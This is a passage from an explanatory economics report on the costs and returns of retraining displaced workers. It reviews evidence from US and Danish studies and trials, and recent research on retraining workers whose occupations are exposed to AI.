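Future losses could also fall on different people. The Swedish declines largely spared the most skilled occupations. Edin and colleagues warn that professionals may have more to lose, because many have spent years learning skills useful mainly in their own occupation and some earn more there than they could elsewhere. In the Goldman Sachs results, however, young graduates lost about half as much as other technology-displaced workers. They limited their losses by switching to jobs with more analytical work, and AI may now reduce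 demand for some of those jobs too.

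## What retraining costs and when it pays

A displaced accountant who can't find similar work may have to choose between taking a lower-paid job and going back to school. Retraining takes time and money now in return for higher pay later, so economists evaluate it like any other investment. The retraining return is the difference between what a person earns after training and what the same person would have earned without it.

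The private return is the worker's increase in after-tax pay, minus tuition, the pay given up during training and any benefits lost. The public return is the government's extra tax revenue and savings on benefits, minus its spending on tuition and income support. The social return is the sum of the two. Taxes and benefits cancel out in that sum because they are transfers between the worker and the government.

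### Costs now, higher pay later

Workers who retrain often lose more in earnings than they pay in tuition. An accountant who quits to study gives up a salary, and one who was laid off gives up the wages from a job they would probably have found during the course. Unemployed people in training work less and search less for jobs than other unemployed people, so their earnings fall behind, which economists call the lock-in effect.

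Many trainees also pay these costs without finishing. In Minaya, Moore and Scott-Clayton's *The Effect of Job Displacement on College Enrollment*, nearly 10% of Ohio workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs later enrolled in a public college. Those who enrolled typically stayed for five semesters, but only 29% of them completed a degree.

Suppose a laid-off accountant could stock shelves for $30,000 a year. Training for two years instead would cost $60,000 in lost pay and $10,000 in tuition, or $70,000 in total. The job after training would pay $6,000 a year more than stocking shelves, and the accountant plans to retire at 65.

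Money that arrives in 20 years is worth less than the same amount today, which could earn interest in the meantime. At an interest rate of 3%, a raise of G dollars a year for N years is worth:

value = G × [1 − (1/1.03)^N] / 0.03

An accountant who starts the course at 35 finishes at 37 and has 28 years of higher pay, worth about $113,000 at the end of the course. One who starts at 55 has only eight years, worth about $42,000. With these numbers, an accountant could start the course as late as age 48 and still recover its cost.

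That calculation assumes that the new skill keeps its value. If it loses 5% of its value each year, the raise shrinks from $6,000 to $5,700 in the second year and $5,415 in the third, and the formula becomes:

value = G × [1 − (0.95/1.03)^N] / 0.08

The 35-year-old's gain falls to about $67,000, which no longer covers the cost. A course in one software package could easily lose value that quickly.

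The risk of dropping out also lowers the expected gain from retraining. Suppose the skill lasts, but a quarter of trainees leave halfway through, having paid half the cost and gained nothing. The average net gain for a 35-year-old falls from $43,000 to about $23,000.

The next table divides the net gain between the worker and the government. It assumes that the skill lasts, everyone finishes the training, taxes take a quarter of all earnings, and the government pays three-quarters of the tuition.

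| Net gain | Start at 35 | Start at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker (private) | +$37,000 | −$16,000 |
| Government (public) | +$6,000 | −$12,000 |
| Both together (social) | +$43,000 | −$28,000 |

The government gains little even from retraining the younger worker, because it loses the tax on the wages they would have earned stocking shelves during the two years of training. It would gain far more if retraining led to decades of work as an accountant for someone who would otherwise have spent them on disability benefits.

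Restoring displaced workers' lost pay takes a large investment. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan consider someone whose pay has fallen from $30,000 to $25,000. If retraining pays as well as ordinary schooling, which returns about 7% a year after inflation, restoring the lost $5,000 requires an investment of just over $70,000. That might mean 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in lost pay. Most public training programs spend far less on each person.

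### Displaced workers in community colleges

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who had earlier measured earnings losses in Pennsylvania, also studied retraining in Washington State. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2002, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2005), they followed about 97,000 people who, between 1990 and 1994, lost a job they had held for at least three years. About 16,000 of them earned community college credits, typically about two-thirds of a full year's worth.

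Because people who return to school may differ from those who don't, Jacobson and colleagues allowed each worker's earnings to have their own level and growth rate. Otherwise, students whose pay was already growing slowly before the layoff would make the courses look less useful than they were. The researchers also allowed for a period after college when earnings were still recovering, which raised their estimates of the long-term gain.

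A full academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of math, science, health or technical vocational courses raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women, but other courses, including business, sales, humanities and social sciences, had very low or possibly no returns. About a third of the gain from the technical courses came from higher hourly wages and the rest from working more hours.

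Workers aged 35 and over gained about 7% per year of study for men and 10% for women, nearly as much as the full group. This is slightly surprising because one might expect older workers, who have fewer years to recover the cost, to enroll only when they anticipated an unusually large raise.

Studying full time was associated with 60% lower earnings during the course for younger workers and 75% lower earnings for older ones. Some of that drop may not be a cost of training, because people who were struggling to find work may have enrolled while they kept looking. The table shows Jacobson and colleagues' estimates of the benefits per dollar of cost, assuming half the drop was a cost of training. They discount future gains at 4%, and the social figures include the estimated economic harm of raising taxes to pay for the courses.

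| Benefit per dollar of cost | Men under 35 | Men 35 and over | Women under 35 | Women 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the trainee | $3.88 | $2.27 | $4.52 | $3.05 |
| To society | $2.04 | $1.34 | $2.04 | $1.49 |

The social return on retraining older men depends on how much of the measured drop in their earnings was a true cost of the courses. The yearly return is 10.8% if none of it was, 6.5% if half was, and 3.9% if all of it was. The subject of the courses matters at least as much. If half the drop was a true cost, technical courses return about 8% a year for older men, while less technical courses have a negative return. About half of displaced men's credits and nearly two-thirds of displaced women's were in the less technical courses.

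The ratios in the table are probably somewhat too high because they include a jump in earnings that appeared even among people who completed only one course. Jacobson and colleagues attribute that jump mainly to differences in who enrolled.

In *How important are fixed effects and time trends in estimating returns*, Dynarski, Jacob and Kreisman (2018) applied the Washington method to about 31,000 Michigan students, most of whom may not have lost a job. When they allowed for each person's own earnings trend, the estimated gain from a two-year degree rose from about $1,900 to $2,300 a quarter, and the gain from a certificate fell from about $900 to $800. The returns stayed positive, but their size depended on how the researchers modeled earnings before college.

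### A more recent test in Ohio

Leung and Pei (2020), in *Further Education During Unemployment*, studied people in Ohio who claimed unemployment benefits between 2004 and 2011. They matched nearly 88,000 people who enrolled in public colleges or technical centers with people who didn't. Each pair had lost their jobs in the same quarter and had similar earnings histories, including any earnings between the layoff and the start of the course. Without matching on those interim earnings, the people who enrolled were already doing worse than their matches before classes began.

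The enrollees earned less than their matches for about two years, then about 7% more in the third and fourth years, so a study that stopped after two years would have found only the lock-in effect. A later version of Leung and Pei's paper puts that gain at 6%. Among people who enrolled early enough for a longer follow-up, the gain had reached 16% by the tenth year.

Almost all of the gain in the first four years came from being employed more often; weekly pay differed little. The gain came from people who moved to a new industry, particularly health care. Only 26% of enrollees earned any credential, compared with more than two-thirds of those who took health courses and went on to work in health care.

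Timing also mattered. People laid off in 2006 and 2007, who often finished their courses during the recession, had no clear gain by the fourth year. Those laid off from 2009 to 2011 gained 8% to 12%. The groups were not identical, but the pattern suggests that even a good course helps little if jobs are scarce when the worker finishes it.

Leung and Pei estimate that the average enrollee recovers their own costs nine years after starting, and that society recovers its costs after 15. They compared enrollees with similar people who didn't enroll, but the enrollees may have been more determined in ways the records don't show. Leung and Pei therefore tested the method on data from an earlier randomized training experiment. It performed well for people with steady work histories, which most Ohio claimants had.

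### Injured workers in Denmark

The strongest evidence on long retraining comes from a study of Danes who could no longer do physical work. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) uses an unusual feature of the Danish education system to separate the effect of a degree from the effect of differences between people who pursue one and people who don't.

Some Danish vocational diplomas give direct admission to a related bachelor's program, while similar ones do not. A carpenter can enroll in construction architecture, but a landscape gardener first has to complete three years of high school. People choose their training at about 16, and injuries come 27 years later on average, so few people would have picked carpentry for its access to a degree in case they got hurt.

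Humlum and colleagues studied craft workers whose ability to earn was permanently reduced by an accident. They compared workers with and without direct admission, weighting the two groups to have similar ages, earnings, jobs and injuries. Ten years after the accident, those with direct admission were about 10 percentage points more likely to have entered higher education, and their average earnings were higher by about 10% of pre-accident earnings.

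If direct admission affects earnings only by getting more people into college, that whole difference must come from the extra 10% who enrolled. They must therefore have gained an average of about 0.10 / 0.10 = 1 times their old pay. Their outcomes are consistent with this. Without the degree, they would have been on disability benefits and earned nothing. With it, about 80% found jobs that paid 25% more than their old ones, so the group's average earnings were about 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 times their old pay.

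Several checks support the comparison. The groups had similar school grades at 16 and parents with similar education and wealth. They earned about the same when they weren't injured and after temporary injuries, which don't lead people to retrain. Workers over 55 had similar outcomes with or without direct admission, as expected if the diploma matters only to people who use it.

The 25% raise is a before-and-after figure, so it doesn't measure the return to retraining. Compared with similar workers who had no accident, the retrained workers earned only about 3% more in their jobs after ten years. Over their lifetimes they earned about 1% less, because they had spent years in school. The return was large because without retraining they would have had no earnings.

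About 68% of the increase in workers' pre-tax pay went to the government through higher taxes and lower benefit payments. The government recovered four times what it spent on tuition and income support, because people who would have drawn disability benefits until retirement paid taxes instead.

Humlum and colleagues calculated that if the same workers had retrained while healthy instead of after an injury, their lifetime income would hardly have changed. The government would have lost money, because the workers would have stopped paying taxes while they studied and would not have needed disability benefits anyway.

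### Effects on mental health and partners

Workers who lose their occupation can lose more than earnings. In *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato (2025) used the same differences in admission rules to study injured men and the women they lived with. Although the injuries were physical, 10% to 15% of the men started taking antidepressants. Retraining prevented about one case of depression, measured by these prescriptions, for every three men who retrained.

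The effect was greatest while the men were still in school, before their pay rose. Having something to do, or better prospects, may therefore have helped more than the later increase in pay.

Retraining injured men also prevented about one case of depression among their partners for every three men who retrained, and this effect grew over time. When injured men had no direct route to a degree, their partners worked less and were more likely to stay in the relationship than the partners of uninjured men. When they had one, their partners' work and mental health suffered much less, and separations rose by about 3 percentage points. Humlum and Plato suggest that women felt freer to leave once the man no longer depended on them.

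The table shows their estimates for each man who retrained at 32, the average age of those who enrolled because they had direct admission. All amounts are present values.

| | Per retrained worker |
|---|---|
| Cost of tuition and income support | −$70,000 |
| Worker's earnings | +$270,000 |
| Partner's earnings | +$90,000 |
| Worker's mental health | +$56,000 |
| Partner's mental health | +$78,000 |

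The last three rows add 83% to the gain in the worker's own earnings, but they are less certain than the earnings figure. The mental health values depend on the assumptions that a year of depression is equivalent to losing a fifth of a year of healthy life and that a healthy year is worth $100,000. Only about 11% of the men retrained because of their diploma, so the effect per retrained man is calculated by multiplying the difference between the two groups by about nine, which also multiplies any error in that difference.

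### Why so few people enroll

Even with these returns, few workers choose long retraining. In Denmark, about 13% of injured workers with direct admission had enrolled in any degree within ten years of the accident. In Ohio, 4.4% of unemployment claims were followed by enrollment within two years. Many of those people might have gone to college anyway. Minaya and colleagues estimate that only about one in every 100 displaced workers enrolls because of the displacement, and 2.5 in every 100 among manufacturing workers.

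Age partly explains which workers retrain. According to the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), roughly 30% of injured Danes in their 20s and 30s went back to school, compared with 7% of those in their 40s and almost nobody over 50. Workers near retirement have too little time to recover the cost, and some retire early instead. But Humlum and colleagues estimate that retraining would pay off for about a third of workers in their 40s. A worker in this group who almost enrolled gave up about $75,000 by not doing so, although the margin of error is wide.

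Direct admission raised enrollment by about 10 percentage points, so admission rules keep some people out. Cutting the journey to the college by an hour would raise enrollment by about 3 points.

Lack of credit is probably a bigger obstacle to retraining in the United States than in Denmark, where tuition is free and injured workers can get income support equal to disability benefits while they study. An American who would eventually gain from a course may be unable to cover two years of living costs or borrow against future pay. In Ohio, each additional ten weeks of unemployment benefits raised enrollment by about 10%, according to Leung and Pei. Jacobson and colleagues argue that if borrowing is the main problem, government-backed loans could finance the same courses at lower public cost than subsidies.

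Counselors and caseworkers in Denmark told Humlum and colleagues that many older workers don't know what they could study. But information alone may not get them to enroll. In a large American experiment in 1996, two mass mailings about education had no effect on enrollment. The mailings went mainly to people who had worked recently, who had less reason to consider a change than people who had just been laid off.

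Taxes and benefits also weaken the incentive to retrain. An injured Danish worker who keeps only about a third of a raise may reasonably decide that four years of study isn't worth it, even when the government would gain a lot.

The people who don't enroll may also have less to gain from retraining. Injured Danes who enrolled because they had direct admission tended to be younger, with better school grades and more educated parents. Humlum and colleagues estimate that returns fall as enrollment expands, but slowly enough that the best enrollment rate for society is about 33% of injured workers, compared with 12% now. For Washington, however, Jacobson and colleagues warn that larger subsidies would mostly attract people who expect smaller gains, and that the net return from training them could be negative.

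### When a machine replaces the skill

Humlum compares injuries to a robot taking over someone's job, because both reduce what a worker can earn from physical work. The comparison is useful, but the return to retraining depends on what the worker would do otherwise, which can be very different for an injured worker and one whose job a robot has taken over.

Suppose an injured carpenter and a displaced accountant, both 35, could each spend four years on a degree that leads to a job paying $60,000. Without the degree, the carpenter would earn nothing and the accountant would earn $50,000 as a bookkeeper. At 3% interest, the degree adds about $1.07 million to the carpenter's later earnings but only $179,000 to the accountant's. The accountant would give up $200,000 in pay while studying, so the degree would lose money even if tuition were free.

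Most displaced workers can usually find some kind of job, and Danes who lost their jobs in mass layoffs rarely went back to school. The Danish returns to retraining are therefore a better guide for the minority of displaced workers who would otherwise never work again than for most others.

The value of retraining also depends on the occupation the degree leads to. Injured nursing assistants could enter nursing programs, but nursing is also physically demanding, and direct admission did not improve their chances of employment. A displaced accountant would face a similar problem with a degree in financial analysis if the same software could do much of that work too.

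The injured workers who did well mostly built on what they already knew, like the carpenters who moved into construction design. "We don't see any craft workers or coal miners taking up programming courses," Humlum told the American Economic Association. An injured carpenter still has knowledge of buildings that employers value, but an accountant replaced by software may have less to build on because their knowledge loses value along with the job.

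Injured workers are also too few to affect pay in the occupations they enter, which is partly why Humlum and colleagues' results held up when they allowed for extra graduates bidding down wages. If a technology sent a large share of an occupation's workers into the same courses at once, they would compete for jobs and each would gain less.

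## What public training programs have done for displaced workers

Few displaced workers spend years earning a degree. Public training programs mostly offer shorter courses, such as a few months of training in truck driving or medical assisting, along with help finding a job. The US government has run such programs on a large scale since 1962, but economists still disagree about whether the courses raise pay.

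In 2023, 70% of people who had been through the main federal programs were working in the second quarter after they left, according to Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*. But some of them would have found work anyway, and nobody can tell how many without a control group.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

People often enroll in training soon after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and many would have recovered some of the loss without training. Economists call the fall in earnings before enrollment Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter.

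Suppose a group of laid-off accountants earned $30,000 in the year they enrolled in a course and $52,000 two years later, a rise of $22,000. Similar accountants who lost their jobs at the same time but didn't enroll went from $30,000 to $50,000, so the course seems to have added only $2,000. But if the accountants who enrolled were also more determined to find work, and would have earned $53,000 without the course, then it lowered their pay by $1,000.

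The bias can also make training look worse than it is, because some people enroll after applying for jobs without success, as some of the unemployed people who went to college in Ohio may have done. Matching trainees with similar people doesn't fully remove the bias in either direction, because administrative records don't show how determined people are or whether they have had a run of bad interviews.

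In 1986 Robert LaLonde, who later co-wrote the studies of displaced workers in Pennsylvania and Washington State, compared the results of a randomized training experiment with estimates from the usual statistical methods. They did not match, as Hyman (2018) recounts in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

### A trial with 34,000 job seekers

Random assignment solves both problems, because chance decides who gets an offer of training. The US Department of Labor commissioned a randomized trial of two programs under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, one for adults and one for workers who had lost their jobs. The research company Mathematica and its partners ran the trial in 28 randomly chosen areas, where more than 34,000 job seekers joined between November 2011 and April 2013. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* compares three groups over the next 30 months.

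| What the programs offered | Share who enrolled in any training |
|---|---|
| Basic services, staff help and training | 50% |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% |
| Basic services only | 34% |

Basic services were mostly self-service tools, such as job listings and computers. Staff help included skills assessments and one-on-one meetings with a career counselor. The limits on what the programs could offer lasted 15 months.

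Staff help raised earnings. People who could get it earned about $7,100 (20%) more over 30 months than those with only basic services, according to surveys, and about $3,300 (7%) more over 36 months, according to employers' records. The surveys include self-employment and informal work, which the records leave out, but some people didn't respond and others may have misremembered. The records cover everyone in the trial, so the lower figure is safer.

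Even 7% is large given how little extra help people received. Those in the staff-help group averaged 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance than those with basic services, though they also attended more workshops and got more help with expenses such as child care and transportation. If they trained, they were more likely to earn a credential, perhaps because counselors steered them toward better courses or supported them during training. At the lower estimate, society gained about $3,000 per person after costs.

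Adding access to training produced no clear further gain. The group with access seemed to earn slightly less than the staff-help group at first, when more of its members were in class, but later caught up.

### How much the trial reveals about training

Access to the programs' training money raised enrollment by only nine percentage points, because many people in the staff-help group paid for courses themselves or found other funding. If training raised a person's pay by $3,000 a year, the average difference between the two groups would be 0.09 × $3,000 = $270 a year, which chance differences between the groups could easily hide. Estimating the effect per extra trainee, as the Danish studies do, would mean dividing the difference by 0.09, which would multiply any error by about eleven.

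Wilson (2019) raises this objection in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, written for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for skills training. Wilson points out that 27% of people with access to program-funded training earned a vocational credential, compared with 22% of the staff-help group. Mathematica also calls the evidence on training inconclusive.

The trial is more informative about the narrower question of what happens when these two programs stop paying for training but other funding remains. On average, job seekers seem to have lost little in the first 30 months. That doesn't show what would have happened if they had been unable to train at all.

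Mathematica doubts that a gain appeared later. The groups were enrolling in training at similar rates by the start of the second year, and the typical trainee had finished about eight months after joining the trial. The training also had weaknesses. Only 41% of people with full access who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees left a course early. Funding for the programs was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money.

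The trial's main results also combine displaced workers with other job seekers. About a quarter of the participants had not worked in the previous five years, and 77% had no education beyond high school, so an accountant laid off after ten years in one job would have been unusual.

### Conflicting results for Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main US program for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. It is relevant to technological change because it paid displaced workers to train for new occupations. Under mid-2000s rules, they could get up to two years of occupational training, plus weekly payments after their ordinary unemployment benefits ran out.

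The law entitled every eligible worker to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) benefits, so researchers could not withhold them at random. Instead, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, matched participants in 26 states with similar manufacturing workers in the same areas who had claimed unemployment benefits. Both groups had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006.

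Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training over four years, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group. About 51% of them earned a credential, compared with 21%. But in the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, though they worked nearly as many weeks. Younger participants had roughly caught up by then, while older ones were still behind. Only 37% of those who trained for an occupation found work in it.

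Hyman reached a very different result by using differences between the government investigators who decided eligibility. When workers, unions or employers filed a petition, a supervisor in Washington assigned it to an investigator, mainly based on who had time. The investigator then decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, even for similar workers in the same industry.

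Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one approves 40%, and the workers in their cases are alike. If the lenient investigator's workers earn an average of $20,000 more over the next ten years, approval must have been worth $20,000 / 0.4 = $50,000 to each additional worker who got it. Humlum and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Danish admission rules.

Hyman used earnings records from 1990 to 2011 for about 300,000 displaced workers. In a simple comparison, approved workers earned $964 less a year after the training period than workers whose petitions had failed. In the comparison based on investigators, approval raised earnings by $10,256 a year.

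| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Participants and similar unemployed workers | Workers with lenient and strict investigators |
| Follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| Estimated effect on earnings | $3,300 lower in the fourth year | About $50,000 higher over ten years |

The $50,000 is net of about $10,000 in pay that workers gave up while training. It is less than nine years at $10,256 would total, partly because years outside the available records count as zero earnings. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and the rest from higher pay.

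The yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. It did not fade in states where training typically lasted longer, so Hyman suggests that shorter courses taught skills that soon went out of date. Workers whose petitions failed may also have caught up as they gradually found better jobs.

### Why the two methods may disagree

The recession probably explains part of the disagreement. Many of the participants Schochet and colleagues studied finished training when jobs were scarcest, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work earlier. The length of the follow-up can't explain the disagreement, because the gains Hyman found began soon after training ended.

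Another likely reason is that people who joined the program already had worse prospects. The extended payments began only after ordinary benefits ran out, so many participants had been out of work for a long time. The comparison group, by contrast, included people who had found jobs quickly. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their benefits, the program seemed to increase employment in the last quarter of the fourth year and leave earnings unchanged. They treat these estimates as an upper limit, because some participants may have used up their benefits only because they were in training.

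Hyman's simple comparison also showed a loss, but the comparison based on investigators' leniency showed a gain. That makes bias in the matched study more plausible, although the two studies cover different people. Leniency matters only for borderline petitions, which one investigator would approve and another would reject. Hyman's sample also excludes people who had earned more than $50,000 a year and mostly represents stand-alone manufacturing plants in rural areas.

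Hyman's estimate is large enough to call for caution. Schochet and colleagues, whom Hyman cites, estimate that only 25% to 45% of approved workers used the program. If approval helped only those workers, they must have gained roughly $110,000 to $200,000 each over ten years, or about four to seven years of their former pay. Hyman considers the results conservative given the low take-up, because they average in people who received nothing. But gains that large are hard to believe unless many participants would otherwise have stopped working, or take-up was much higher in Hyman's sample.

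The direction of Hyman's result is therefore more convincing than its size. The value to taxpayers is also uncertain. Hyman estimates a return to society of 9.1% a year if raising a dollar of tax does 25 cents of economic harm, but zero if it does 75 cents.

### Short-run losses and later gains

Many kinds of program in many countries show a similar delay before gains appear. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined estimates from more than 200 studies of programs for unemployed people, including training, help with job search and subsidized jobs. On average, the programs had almost no effect in the short run but became more effective two to three years after people completed them. Programs that built skills had larger average gains, and the timing of their effects differed from that of other programs.

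The trial of the Workforce Investment Act programs followed the typical trainee for about two years after the course, so it may have missed part of any gain. But Mathematica points out that in most earlier studies that found gains for similar people, the gains appeared within three years of enrollment.

Card and colleagues found larger effects for women and the long-term unemployed. Programs were also more likely to help in a recession. In Ohio, however, people who finished their courses during the recession had no clear gain by the fourth year. These results are compatible if the gain depends on when people start. Someone who enrolls during a slump gives up little pay, because jobs are scarce, and may finish when employers are hiring again.

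These are averages over very different programs, and they don't show that a particular course will help.

### Training for jobs that local employers need to fill

Programs that train people for specific local industries have produced some of the largest earnings gains in US trials. They work with employers to choose occupations, teach both the skills for those occupations and general workplace skills, and help people find a job at the end. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews four randomized evaluations of such programs, in fields such as health care, information technology and manufacturing. Three of the evaluations followed people for five to eleven years and found earnings gains of 12% to 34% in the last year of data.

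The largest early gains came from Year Up, a one-year program that gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship. Its participants earned 39% more than the control group in the second year and 34% more in the fifth. An evaluation of three established programs for low-income adults found a 29% earnings gain in the second year.

Most of the earnings gain came from better-paid jobs, and only a small part came from higher employment. In WorkAdvance, a trial with four training providers, access to the program more than doubled the share of people working in the targeted industries after two years. Two of the providers at first placed many people directly in jobs, but later trained more of them before placement. Katz and colleagues consider this shift suggestive evidence that the training mattered as well as the help with finding work.

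Employers may provide too little of this training themselves. A hospital that pays to certify a technician could lose the technician to another hospital, which would benefit from the certificate without paying for it.

### Who gets in, and whether the gains spread

These programs screen applicants before admitting them. WorkAdvance providers required reading and math skills at levels from sixth to tenth grade, and sometimes a high school diploma. They could also require a drug test. Applicants had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably discouraged the least motivated.

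Both the treatment and control groups had passed the screening before researchers assigned them at random, so it doesn't bias the trials. But it limits who the results apply to. A program open to everyone might have more dropouts and smaller gains.

Most participants were also unlike displaced professionals. They had low incomes, and many were out of work when they applied. Few had a college degree, and Year Up admits only people aged 18 to 24. A course that moves someone from low-paid work into a technician's job can raise their pay by a third, but it might lead to a pay cut for an accountant who earned $70,000 before a layoff.

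Scaling up has had mixed results. WorkAdvance tested whether other organizations could copy a successful model, and two of its four providers essentially built new programs for the trial. Together, the four raised earnings by 14% in the second year, about half the gain at the three established programs. Per Scholas, an experienced provider of technology training in New York, raised earnings by 26%, while St. Nicks Alliance had little effect. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* reports that WorkAdvance produced gains "for some programs in some years" during its first three years.

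Year Up was already running in several cities when it was evaluated, so large gains are possible at more than one site. Governments and companies have since put more money into the approach. J-PAL (2022), a research center that promotes randomized trials, lists the federal Good Jobs Challenge of 2021 and a $100 million investment by Google among the examples. The spending shows confidence in the model, but larger programs still need their own trials.

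A large program could also change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. If a hospital would have filled its ten technician openings anyway, hiring ten trainees means that ten other applicants have to look elsewhere. A trial comparing trainees with a control group measures the trainees' gain but can miss the other applicants' loss. Jacobs raises this concern and doubts that the results will generalize. The problem would be smaller where employers can't find enough qualified people, which is where these programs try to operate.

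### Applying the record to AI

The programs with the largest gains trained people for occupations in which local employers were hiring, led to certificates those employers recognized, and supported people until they had a job. They also selected applicants who were likely to finish. The trials tested these features together, so they can't show how much each one contributed. The evidence for individual help with job search is better, because the Workforce Investment Act trial tested it separately from training.

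Economists and policy researchers have drawn different conclusions from this record for workers displaced by AI. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, a review for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Leibenluft (2026) argues that Trade Adjustment Assistance failed mainly because it reached too few people. By one estimate, competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, but House members introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) in March.

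Leibenluft recommends helping displaced workers quickly and making most support available to all of them, whatever caused the layoff. Workers sometimes waited months or years for Trade Adjustment Assistance while officials decided whether imports had caused their layoffs. Hyman's method also supports this argument, because it works only if investigators disagree about similar cases. Deciding whether AI caused a layoff could be even harder. An accountant might lose a job because the employer bought new software, because a client did, or because a competitor used such software to cut prices.

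Leibenluft recommends training programs that work closely with employers, along with enough income support for people to finish them. Wage insurance may suit older workers better than a long course.

Jacobs is more skeptical and warns policymakers not to assume that public retraining will help workers adjust to AI. Jacobs bases this warning partly on the Workforce Investment Act trial and the matched study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, and doesn't consider Hyman's results. Jacobs's other reasons don't depend on those studies. There may be too few good jobs to retrain for, and some people can't afford to stop working or don't want to start again. There is also little direct evidence on retraining for workers displaced by automation.

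Training providers would also have to predict which occupations will still be hiring when their students finish. Jacobs notes that people often seem to retrain from one occupation that is vulnerable to automation into another. Shorter courses reduce this risk because providers don't have to predict as far ahead. The gains Hyman found faded where training was short, but WorkAdvance, whose occupational skills courses all lasted 32 weeks or less, still had an average gain of 11% five to six years after people joined.

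## Retraining workers from occupations exposed to AI

An accountant who retrains because of AI needs an occupation that pays well and that AI won't soon disrupt too. The main federal training program in the United States now operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Its records show participants' pay before and after the program and, in some cases, their occupations. Two groups of researchers have used these records to study how well the program helps people adjust to new technology. One found that workers from AI-exposed occupations gain a lot from retraining, while the other found that the program rarely moves people into work that is harder to automate.

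### Trainees and similar job seekers

The more optimistic study is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). It began with more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023. Only 22% had the necessary occupation codes, and further exclusions left about 108,000.

Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help. Both people in a pair left the program in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with similar AI exposure. They were also as similar as possible in age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this comparison accounts for ordinary recovery after a layoff. The two groups had earned nearly the same before entering the program, although the researchers didn't match on earnings.

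The main exposure measure is a 2017 score for how well machine learning suits an occupation's tasks. An occupation counts as more exposed if it scores above the median. The table shows, in 2010 dollars, how much more trainees earned than their matches in the nine months after leaving the program. The first two rows group trainees by their old occupation, and the last two by the occupation they were training for.

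| Trainees | Extra earnings per quarter |
|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $1,466 |
| From less exposed occupations | $1,945 |
| Training for more exposed occupations | $1,039 |
| Training for less exposed occupations | $2,272 |

The first gain, $1,466 a quarter, is about 13% of what those trainees had earned before, and it doesn't account for any pay they gave up while training. They spent 1.9 quarters longer in the program than the people they were matched with. Someone who gave up their usual pay for that long would lose about $21,000, which would take three and a half years to recover at that rate.

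The estimates also depend on who got into training. Hyman and colleagues argue that admission is partly random because caseworkers decide who can train. But caseworkers may also choose people who seem likely to do well for reasons the records don't show.

### What changed in the later version

That version of the study appeared in August 2025. In a later version, Hyman and colleagues used 1.9 million periods of training, extended the data to 2024 and put more emphasis on how returns changed over time. The return to training rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024 for workers from more exposed occupations, while it was high throughout for those from less exposed occupations. In the August version, most of the gains in both groups had come in recent years.

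The explanation for the rise also changed between versions. The August version emphasized the tight labor market after the pandemic, when employers short of staff considered people they would normally have rejected, and a training certificate may have helped them choose. This conflicted with Card and colleagues' finding that programs tend to help more in recessions. The later version attributes the rise mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to more programs teaching skills that complement AI.

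Both explanations could be partly right. A tight labor market also helps people who didn't train, so it can explain a higher return only if it helped trainees more. If it did, the return could fall again when employers have plenty of applicants, which is when displaced workers would need it most.

### Training toward AI or away from it

People who trained for more exposed occupations gained $1,039, which Hyman and colleagues describe as a 29% penalty relative to the $1,466 average for everyone who came from an exposed occupation. The $1,039 is 54% less than the $2,272 gained by people who trained for less exposed occupations.

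The choice of occupation may not have caused the whole difference. People who trained for more exposed occupations had earned about $2,200 more a quarter before training, so they may have had less room to improve. They also weren't necessarily learning to use AI. Office clerk, for example, counts as an exposed occupation because machine learning suits many of a clerk's tasks.

Among trainees, customer service representatives often became truck drivers or movers, whose work is less exposed to AI. Nursing assistants became registered nurses, with higher pay and about the same exposure. Paralegals tended to move into more exposed jobs, such as processing insurance claims.

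To compare occupations, Hyman and colleagues built an AI Retrainability Index, which is meant to be highest where trainees move into more exposed work and earn more. In the August version, the index for occupation *i* is:

index = sum over new occupations *j* of (1/n) × E × M(Y)

Here n is the number of trainees who moved from *i* to *j*. E is the change in their AI exposure minus the change for their matches, and Y is the same difference for log earnings. M rescales Y so that its lowest value across all moves becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

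Suppose Y, the change in log earnings relative to the match, ranges from −0.3 to 0.5 across all moves. One accountant becomes a data analyst, which raises exposure by 0.4 and gives a Y of 0.1. M is then (0.1 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.5, and the move adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the index. If Y were −0.1 instead, M would be 0.25 and the move would still add 0.1. An occupation can therefore score above zero even if its trainees lost pay.

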